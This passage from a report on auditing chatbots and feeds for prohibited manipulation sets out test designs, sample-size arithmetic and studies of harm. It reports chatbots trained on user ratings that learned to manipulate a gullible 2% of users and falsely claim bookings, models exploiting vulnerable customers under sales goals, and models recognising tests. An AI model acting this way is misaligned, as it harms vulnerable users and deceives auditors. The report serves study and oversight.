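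Tests in which adults pose as teenagers can breach the companies' terms of service. Torney (2025), who worked on Common Sense Media's tests, told the US Senate that some terms could be read as forbidding this. A company might not sue a child-safety group, but it could close the group's accounts before the tests are finished.

### Manipulation that targets a few users

A chatbot can learn to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round of training made the model more likely to give replies like those the users had approved.

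In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

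Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are dependent on it, and the model manipulates 90% of them and nobody else. Its average rate over all users is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, which looks incidental. An auditor who ran 50 conversations with randomly drawn personas would have a 40% chance of seeing no manipulation (0.982⁵⁰). With 50 conversations using dependent personas and 50 using their controls, the auditor would expect to find 45 cases in the first group and none in the second. The auditor should therefore report results for each persona separately and never rely on the average alone.

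Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) and toxic language did not detect the problem. The model's scores were the same before and after training with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but barely reduced the harm. Williams and colleagues also tried removing problematic conversations from the training data, after which a booking assistant in another setting stopped falsely claiming that it had made a reservation and began to talk customers out of travelling instead.

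These experiments used small models and only simulated users, but OpenAI has trained a commercial model on this kind of feedback. In April 2025, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That update affected users in general, so it doesn't confirm that a commercial model learned to single out a few users.

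Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence of selective conduct in recent models, though the cause was an instruction rather than training on approval. They measured how much more a sales goal increased exploitative replies to customers in a vulnerable situation than to other customers. For example, if the goal raised the rate of exploitative replies from 5% to 25% for customers short of money and from 4% to 14% for customers who were not, the increases would be 20 and 10 points, and the targeting effect would be 10 points. In the nine open models, the actual effect was 10.4 points for customers short of money, 6.7 for those in distress, −3.4 for those who knew little about the subject, and about zero for those with nobody to ask. The average over the four situations would have been only 3 or 4 points.

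Of the 15 models, 12 targeted distress or money trouble. GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite with money trouble, and once advised a customer short of money against buying the seat reservation it was supposed to sell. An outside auditor can't repeat this calculation on a real company's system, because that requires switching off the sales goal, but can still compare vulnerable personas with their controls.

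### Whether the system recognises the test

All of these results depend on the chatbot treating testers as it treats the public, but models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in a November 2026 review by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports more signs of this recognition than in earlier models. A model may notice a test and still behave as usual, so recognition alone isn't the deception that the European Commission's guidelines describe.

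A model is more likely to recognise that it is being tested if the scenario is artificial. Automated audits can measure this to some extent. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), language models graded each test for the tested model's conduct, the realism of the scenario, and signs that the model had recognised the test. Giving an auditing model real material doesn't always make its scenarios more realistic. When one auditing model received a real codebase, the realism score of its scenarios fell slightly, from 7.8 to 7.4.

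Seven annotators could not tell Huang and colleagues' rewritten messages from real ones, but a model trained on millions of conversations may detect patterns that people miss. Rather than rely on human judgement, an auditor can deliberately vary the clues that might reveal a test. Half the personas could write polished paragraphs from new accounts in a data centre, and the other half short, careless messages from phones with weeks of ordinary use. If the app pleads with 40% of the second group and 10% of the first, some difference between the groups is affecting its conduct. The auditor would then need the company's code or logs to find out whether the app detects tests or simply treats new customers differently.

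### Donated conversations and company logs

Data donation avoids this problem because the conversations took place before anyone planned an audit. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. Of 553 transcripts, 145 were long enough to analyse and concerned the user's real life. Replika mostly answered distress with questions, while Character.AI had no dominant response, possibly because its transcripts involved 112 different characters. The researchers could not see the characters' configurations, and users may have withheld their most embarrassing conversations.

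In one study, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. An analysis of the study found that when users expressed inner distress, the share of replies that asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The chatbot also increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. This isn't manipulation, and some referrals may have been wise, but it shows that a chatbot's conduct can change considerably within a month, which a test lasting one afternoon would have missed.

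In the same study, the language model that labelled the transcripts missed about two-thirds of the replies in which the chatbot disagreed, set a boundary or made a referral. An auditor who relied on those labels would conclude that the chatbot went along with users more often than it did.

Company logs cover all users, including those who would never donate a conversation. They could show how often the app sends pleading messages to users who say goodbye after midnight, and whether it does so more with those who log in ten times a day. They would also help an auditor find a susceptible 2% of users whom no test persona represented. Williams and colleagues note that searching for this kind of learned targeting requires conversations like those used in training, which outsiders normally don't have.

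Even complete logs don't show what the user would have done otherwise. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a benchmark can't measure its success, and that a simulated user is only as informative as it is realistic. For the manipulation bans, conversation tests provide the strongest evidence on which techniques a chatbot uses and whether it treats users unequally.

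### Regulators that have tested chatbots

Some authorities have used simple versions of these tests. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited press reports and tests in which the app gave replies unsuitable for children and did not check users' ages. In 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros for breaching data protection law. It did not have to show that Replika had distorted anyone's decisions.

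The Dutch data protection authority tested nine friendship and mental health chatbot apps and published the results in February 2025. It publicly warned that many replies were unreliable or harmful and that the apps rarely referred users in crisis to professional help, but it did not issue a fine.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor their companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC was opening an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, information that a tester posing as a 14-year-old can't get from the app's replies.

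## Experiments that measure whether people's decisions changed

Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells a customer that an offer expires at midnight, and the customer takes out the loan. A conversation test can record the false deadline, but it can't determine whether the customer would have taken the loan without it. This matters because Article 5(1)(a) refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. An auditor needs an experiment on people to estimate how the false deadline affected their decisions.

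### Random assignment and the average effect

The auditor can't simply compare customers who saw the deadline with customers who didn't, because the chatbot may mention the deadline mostly to people who already seem keen to borrow. Those people would borrow more often anyway. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes the same problem in observational research on social media, where users largely choose what they see.

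Random assignment keeps differences between customers from being mistaken for an effect of a false deadline on a loan offer, because chance decides who sees the deadline. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in income, eagerness to borrow and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. The average effect is the mean outcome with the technique minus the mean outcome without it. If 12% of customers borrow when they see the false deadline and 10% borrow when they don't, the average effect is 2 percentage points.

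This figure measures the deadline's net effect on the group, so auditors can't tell from it what any one customer would have done without the deadline. The deadline may have pushed two customers in a hundred into borrowing and left the rest unaffected, or it may have pushed five into borrowing and deterred three who would otherwise have borrowed.

The experiment does show that at least two of every 12 customers who borrowed after seeing the deadline would not have borrowed without it. An authority could use this to show that the technique changes decisions, since the manipulation bans also cover effects on groups. But if the number is exactly two, an individual borrower who sued the lender would have only a one-in-six chance of being among those affected.

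### How many people an experiment needs

A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group, or arm, of an experiment:

n ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Each arm needs about 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*² people, where *p* is the average of the two rates and *d* is the difference the auditor wants to detect. This gives the experiment about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. For a rise from 10% to 12%, *p* is 0.11 and *d* is 0.02, so each arm needs 16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.0004, or about 3,900 people.

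Because the rule squares *d*, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed. With only 200 people per arm, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so a company could not use a result of "no significant effect" to rule out a 5-point rise in borrowing.

Large effects on a few people are especially easy to miss. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to identify the most susceptible 2% of its users and manipulate only them. If a technique raised borrowing among those users from 10% to 60% and affected nobody else, the overall rate would rise by 1 percentage point, and the auditor would need about 15,000 people per arm to detect it. If the auditor could identify the susceptible users in advance, about 15 per arm would be enough. But these may be the people an auditor should be most reluctant to expose to the technique.

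### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

The best-known experiments on feeds took place around the US election of November 2020, when Meta worked with academics to change what consenting users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users of Facebook and Instagram a feed with the newest posts first, while other participants kept the usual algorithm. The chronological feed substantially reduced the time users spent on the platforms and showed them more political and untrustworthy content, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

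A related experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. It found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party.

These studies, which people often cite as evidence that feeds have little influence, found that feeds affect how long people stay on a platform. For the manipulation bans, that effect may matter more than the lack of an effect on politics, because staying longer is a change in behaviour.

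The results also depend on which algorithm Meta was running. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit misinformation about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the control group's feed.

Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the emergency changes caused that whole fall and had the same effect on the experiment's algorithmic feed, the gap under the ordinary algorithm would have been about 22%. The true figure is uncertain because the two teams defined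 untrustworthy content differently and the periods don't match exactly.

The original researchers replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published their study. They had already acknowledged in the paper that the results might have differed under another ranking system. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the journal's editor that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

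The random assignment is still valid, so the experiment shows what happened when people left the algorithm that Meta was running in those weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the algorithm Meta ran before and afterwards. An auditor who works with a platform should ask for a dated list of all ranking changes. Otherwise, a company that knows about a study could improve its algorithm just until the study ends.

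### Experiments on X without the platform's help

Researchers can also run feed experiments independently. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports one that was possible because X let people choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

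Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative views on several questions. For example, 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those assigned to the algorithmic feed were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

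The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after switching it off. This suggests that the 2020 experiments, which only switched the algorithm off, could have missed effects it had already had. Audits of companion apps could have the same problem. If users have grown dependent on an app over a year, a month without its pleas to stay may change very little, even if those pleas helped cause the dependence.

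About 15% of participants did not report using their assigned feed most of the time. Gauthier and colleagues still counted everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, because people who follow instructions may differ from people who don't. This keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the algorithm's effect.

An auditor can test one kind of content, rather than a whole algorithm, by reordering the feed. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on 1,256 American X users that did this with a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension moved these posts down for some people and inserted extra ones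 for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the opposite signs make the result more convincing. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Participants had to use X in a desktop browser, and an auditor could not use such an extension inside TikTok's phone app.

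In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a ranking algorithm gives people what they want, which neither of the previous experiments did. They studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they mixed the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking with the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. The algorithm selected more angry tweets and more hostility towards the other party than appeared in the newest tweets, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

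Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in 715 users' feeds with the values those users said they held. As the title indicates, they trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. Companies often defend their feeds by arguing that clicks show what people want, and this study weakens that defence. A company could still reply that its feed merely follows its users' inconsistent behaviour. People may also say they want worthier content than they really want, and the study did not measure whether their decisions changed.

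### Political persuasion by chatbots

Experiments with chatbots can control the technique much more closely, because the researchers write the instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking, for nine minutes on average, to a model that was trying to persuade them. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than those of a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, more than a third of the effect remained after a month.

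Telling models to use facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the person never added more than 1 point. These results look more like lawful persuasion than manipulation, except that many of the "facts" were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

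It is hard to tell from this whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it became no more persuasive. But that instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of deception. A better test would compare a model whose claims go unchecked with one whose false claims are removed by a fact-checker before people see them.

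*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, selected persuaders and elite debaters, including four world champions. This comparison helps show how strongly a system influences people. But outperforming a champion is not evidence of a prohibited technique, since a champion can win by honest argument.

### Chatbots that steer purchases

Shopping experiments measure people's choices rather than their opinions. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) found that a chatbot could shift people's choice between two products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic shop, where 2,012 American readers each chose one of 5,495 e-books to receive. The software randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored",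 so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Each of the five arms had about 400 people, as the sample-size rule requires for detecting a 10-point difference when the rates are near 50%. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books, scoring people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
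|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The neutral chatbot is a better baseline than the search engine because it differs from the persuasive chatbot only in the instruction to persuade. That instruction raised the choice of sponsored books by 34 percentage points. The warning and labels reduced the effect by less than 6 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant, so a company could not assume that disclosure ensures that its customers decide freely.

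The chatbots rarely made up facts. They praised sponsored books, added caveats to the others, or described the others flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot criticised the alternatives, but the researchers did not randomise this tactic, so they can't be sure it caused the choices.

Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar instead of their book. The share who kept the book ranged from 30% to 39% across the arms, with no significant differences, which suggests that persuaded people valued their choice about as much as the others did. The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion arms and by 1 point in the search arm.

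This second choice is a good way to study informed decisions, because a user who changes their mind after learning how the system influenced them probably lacked information that mattered to the decision. However, most people did not change their minds, and a company would stress that. The books also cost $7.40 on average, so even a clearly manipulated purchase would fall far short of significant harm.

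### Separating manipulation from persuasion

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* comes closer to the legal question. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Chance assigned them to one of three groups:

- A control group read cards with arguments that favoured one option.
- A second group talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but instructions not to deceive.
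- A third group talked to the same model with the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

The study reports odds ratios, which are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. In the investment task, participants could stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. In the third group, 62.3% did so, compared with 52.1% in the control group. The share was about a fifth higher, although the odds ratio was 1.52. The table gives percentages for this result and two others, calculated from the published counts.

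| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment: staked bonus money | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Health: switched preference to the promoted supplement | 46.3% | 40.7% | 55.1% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

To isolate the effect of the manipulative tactics, an auditor has to compare the last two columns. For the investment bonus, the difference is 2.4 points with a margin of error of about 4, so the tactics may have added nothing. In health, the tactics made people about 14 points more likely to switch their preference but had no significant effect on whether they paid for a supplement.

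The full results show the same pattern across 12 outcomes, six about beliefs and six about actions. The tactics made a significant difference between the two chatbot groups on three of the belief outcomes and none of the action outcomes. An auditor who measured only beliefs could therefore report an effect even though the tactics had no detectable effect on people's actions.

This result is limited evidence for either side. The "non-manipulative" chatbot also hid its goal, and in the policy conversations 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 30.3% for the manipulative chatbot, so a cleaner comparison might have found a larger effect. But participants rated the non-manipulative health chatbot as less knowledgeable, so the manipulative one may have changed more minds partly because it seemed more knowledgeable.

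In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more often when it maligned other groups. Counting manipulative phrases in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do. These correlations don't show that appeals to fear are ineffective, because the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

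De Freitas and colleagues, who had recorded companion apps' replies to goodbyes, found a clearer effect on behaviour. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies to a goodbye produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as neutral ones. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. This is good evidence that the technique works, although a few extra messages in an experiment are far less than serious harm.

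### A comparison that fits the ban

For the lender's chatbot, the auditor could use three arms:

| Arm | What the chatbot does | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Gives the costs and risks of borrowing and of the alternatives | The rate of borrowing without persuasion |
| Honest persuasion | Gives the same facts, discloses that it works for the lender, and argues for the loan | The effect of lawful persuasion, compared with the neutral arm |
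| Suspected technique | Makes the same argument and adds the false deadline | The effect of the technique, compared with honest persuasion |

Suppose 10% of people borrow without the chatbot, 14% with the chatbot but no deadline, and 15% with both. The chatbot's total effect is 5 percentage points, but the deadline accounts for only 1. Detecting that 1-point difference would take about 20,000 people per arm. The lender could truthfully say that most of its chatbot's influence was lawful, and an auditor who hadn't tested the chatbot without the deadline couldn't show how much the deadline added.

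Before the experiment starts, the auditor should choose one main outcome that is as close as possible to the harmful decision. Signing a loan agreement is a better outcome to measure than clicking "tell me more", which is better than rating how attractive the loan seems. In the investment experiment, people could stake money on a safe or a risky strategy, so staking money showed that they acted, but not that they acted against their interests.

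The auditor can test whether the technique impaired an informed decision by questioning participants afterwards about the loan and the deadline, then revealing the deception and letting them choose again, as Salvi and colleagues did.

The participants should also resemble the system's users in the EU. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* found differences between India and the two Western countries it studied, Britain and the United States, in 22 of 24 comparisons. The two Western countries were more alike, but results may still differ in EU countries such as Poland or Portugal.

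### What an auditor may not do to people

The most informative experiment would offer ruinous loans to people in debt, with and without a false deadline, and count how many accepted. No ethics committee should approve it, because if the deadline sways people as the auditor suspects, the experiment will harm them, and the people most useful to the study are also the least able to protect themselves.

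DeepMind's researchers thought it indefensible to cause real harm, so they used bonuses of a few dollars and invented funds and supplements. This protects participants but makes the results harder to apply to real life. People may take risks with a small bonus that they wouldn't take with their rent money. An auditor who sees a healthy adult resist a chatbot's pleas for ten minutes also learns little about how the chatbot would affect a lonely teenager who has talked to it every night for months.

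One way around this is to remove a technique instead of adding one. If a lender already shows the false deadline to everyone, the auditor could persuade it to remove the deadline for a random half of its customers. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, but the other half would still see the deadline, so the auditor should set a rule in advance for ending the test once the evidence of harm is strong enough. As the experiment on X showed, a test that removes something can also miss effects that have already become habits.

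### Using the company's own past experiments

The company may already have run an experiment that the auditor can't run. Platforms routinely use A/B tests to choose their ranking algorithms, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms select for users' continued use. Reusing data from past tests exposes nobody to anything new, and the data record what real customers did with their own money and time. The tests can also be very large. With 100,000 customers per arm, the margin of error around a rise from 10% to 12% in the share of customers who borrow would be less than 0.3 percentage points.

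An auditor with a legal right to these results should ask for a complete list of tests, with dates, not just the results the company chooses to send. A company that tests a technique 20 times can easily find one reassuring result. The list should include other changes made during each test because they can affect the result, which is why Meta's emergency measures mattered in 2020.

The auditor then has to check that the assignment was random. *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024) shows that mistakes can go unnoticed. The archive contains 32,487 experiments by an American media site, and its creators issued the correction after two outside researchers alerted them to an imbalance in the randomisation.

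An auditor can quickly check an experiment by comparing its group sizes. If a company meant to split 100,000 users equally but recorded 50,800 in one group and 49,200 in the other, an imbalance that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. The software may have lost users from one group, perhaps because a slow page made them leave before it recorded them. The auditor shouldn't trust the comparison until the company has explained the imbalance.

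A valid test may still not measure what an auditor needs to know. Companies often compare two versions of a technique, such as a red countdown and a blue one, but the auditor needs a comparison group that sees no countdown. Companies also tend to measure sales or return visits over a week or two.

The auditor can partly solve the second problem by obtaining the original list of which users were in which group. Because the users were assigned at random, the auditor can compare the groups on outcomes that the company never analysed, such as night-time use, refund requests or missed loan payments a year later. This works only if the company kept the list and did not show the technique to everyone as soon as the test ended.

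## Linking changed behaviour to significant harm

An auditor can use a lender's records to check whether customers who were manipulated into taking a loan later missed payments. Psychological harm is much harder to trace. If a companion app pleads with a 15-year-old to stay and keeps them talking until two in the morning, its logs will record the late night but not a hospital admission six months later, which may also have had other causes.

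An auditor can draw on six main kinds of evidence to connect the behaviour to the harm:

| Evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long randomised trial | Whether the system causes a common harm | Usually too small for rare injuries and too short for slow ones |
| Cohort study, which follows people over time without assigning them to anything | Whether heavy users later suffer more harm than light users | The two groups may differ in ways nobody measured |
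| Provider logs | How many users show warning signs, and what the system told them beforehand | They miss what happens offline |
| Complaints | What can go wrong, and when the company learned of it | Nobody knows how many injured users never complain |
| Clinical case report | How one injury came about | One patient, with no comparison |
| Internal documents | What the company knew, and sometimes the results of its own experiments | One side of a lawsuit often selects them |

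A case report can be quite strong evidence of what caused an injury if the injury is unusual. In 2025, three American doctors described a 60-year-old man who had replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital paranoid and later hallucinated, and the doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which is now very rare. They never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. This is good evidence that a chatbot's answer can lead to serious injury, although a careless answer isn't a manipulative technique. A report of one companion app user with depression would be much weaker evidence, because depression is common and has many causes.

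### What zero cases can rule out

If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no harmful outcome, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is close to e^(−3000*p*). The upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, that rate is about 3/3,000. The same reasoning gives 3/*n* for any large sample of *n* conversations with no cases.

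If 100 million people each have one such conversation, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 harmed people. Larger samples lower this number slowly:

| Conversations with no harmful outcome | Upper bound | People among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 100 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Reporting that the chatbot may have harmed 100,000 people would wrongly suggest that the audit had found signs of harm. The company also can't cite the clean sample as proof of safety.

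The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent and that the auditor would recognise every harmful outcome. If the auditor notices only half of them, the upper bound on the rate of harm doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 conversations come from 60 people, and harm depends mostly on who the user is, the effective sample size is closer to 60 and the bound is closer to 5%. Simulated users can't suffer harm, so a test with them that finds no problems can only put an upper bound on how often the chatbot misbehaves.

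### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

Providers can search far more conversations than an auditor can. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for the users active in a given week:

- About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.
- About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.
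- About 0.15% showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so the first two figures correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Some people belong to more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

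To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the warning signs, asked outside clinicians to review them, and looked for the signs in real conversations. It described the results as initial and warned that they might change materially. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its detection system misses fewer real cases, but this can distort the total when cases are rare. Suppose 0.1% of users are in crisis, and the system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.19% of users, nearly twice the true share, and more than half of those flagged will not be in crisis. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the error rates needed to correct for this.

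Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT had caused a crisis. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults reported having made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with a weekly share of ChatGPT users, but it shows that any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, even if it does them no harm or helps them. The attachment figure is somewhat different, because nobody becomes attached to ChatGPT without using it, but OpenAI did not report what happened to these users afterwards.

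OpenAI also estimated that, in these areas, a model update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. This measures what the chatbot writes, not how its users fare. A better test would be to give the update to a random half of users first and compare how many in each half showed signs of suicidal planning over the following months. An authority could ask OpenAI whether it has run such a comparison.

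Auditors with access to logs can use the estimates to choose a better sample. If 0.15% of 100 million users show signs of suicidal planning, that is 150,000 people. An auditor who reviews conversations with 3,000 of them and finds no harmful reply can put an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 150 people, on the share of this group who received one. The bound doesn't cover other users, but a harmful reply could injure this group most.

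### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a randomised trial to find out whether a chatbot affects its users' well-being. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid participants 100 dollars, according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

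People who used either voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. For the expressive voice, the difference in dependence was about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but also less dependent.

These estimates adjust for how long people talked, which makes them harder to interpret. The expressive voice led people to talk for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who talked for six minutes a day was therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group. Because the adjustment compares people who talked for similar lengths of time, it partly undoes the random assignment. An auditor should also ask for the unadjusted comparison.

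The trial's best-known result is that heavier users were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more dependent. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked to the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, which helps, but a divorce in the second week could still make someone lonelier and lead them to use the chatbot more. Surveys of companion app users have the same problem. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users had smaller social networks, but could not establish whether the app had replaced their friends or they had turned to it because they had few.

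The trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline includes any dependence that formed in that week. Nearly three-quarters of participants had never used a companion app, and the average participant talked for about five minutes a day. The results are therefore weak evidence about heavy users, such as a teenager who confides in a companion app for three hours every night.

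Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues later tested the chatbot's manner more directly. In trials with 3,532 people, reported in December 2025, they varied how eager a language model was to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less but became more attached to them, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to mental or social health. Because the researchers randomised the model's manner, this is much better evidence that a design can cause attachment. But attachment is only a step towards significant harm, and four weeks is a short time in which to see whether that harm follows.

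### Social media and teenagers

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots, and they still disagree about how much it harms teenagers. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that the analysis had combined social media with other screen use, and girls with boys. They found a considerably stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls.

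Both analyses measured correlations. A cohort study can at least show what came first. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years and reported their results in 2025. When a child's social media use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more social media use.

Something else could still have caused both the changed behaviour and the harm. Suppose 24% of bullied teenagers become depressed and 4% of other teenagers do, regardless of how much they use an app. If 40% of heavy users and 10% of light users are bullied, 12% of heavy users and 6% of light users will become depressed. Heavy use would appear to double the risk of depression even though it had no effect.

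Experiments avoid this problem, and they mostly find small average effects. In another of the 2020 election experiments with Meta, academics paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by about 0.04. In a 2024 review of 27 experiments, Christopher Ferguson found no statistically significant average effect on mental health. Haidt objects that many of these experiments lasted a week or less, and people may still miss the app that soon after quitting. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, but accepted that it could harm some adolescents.

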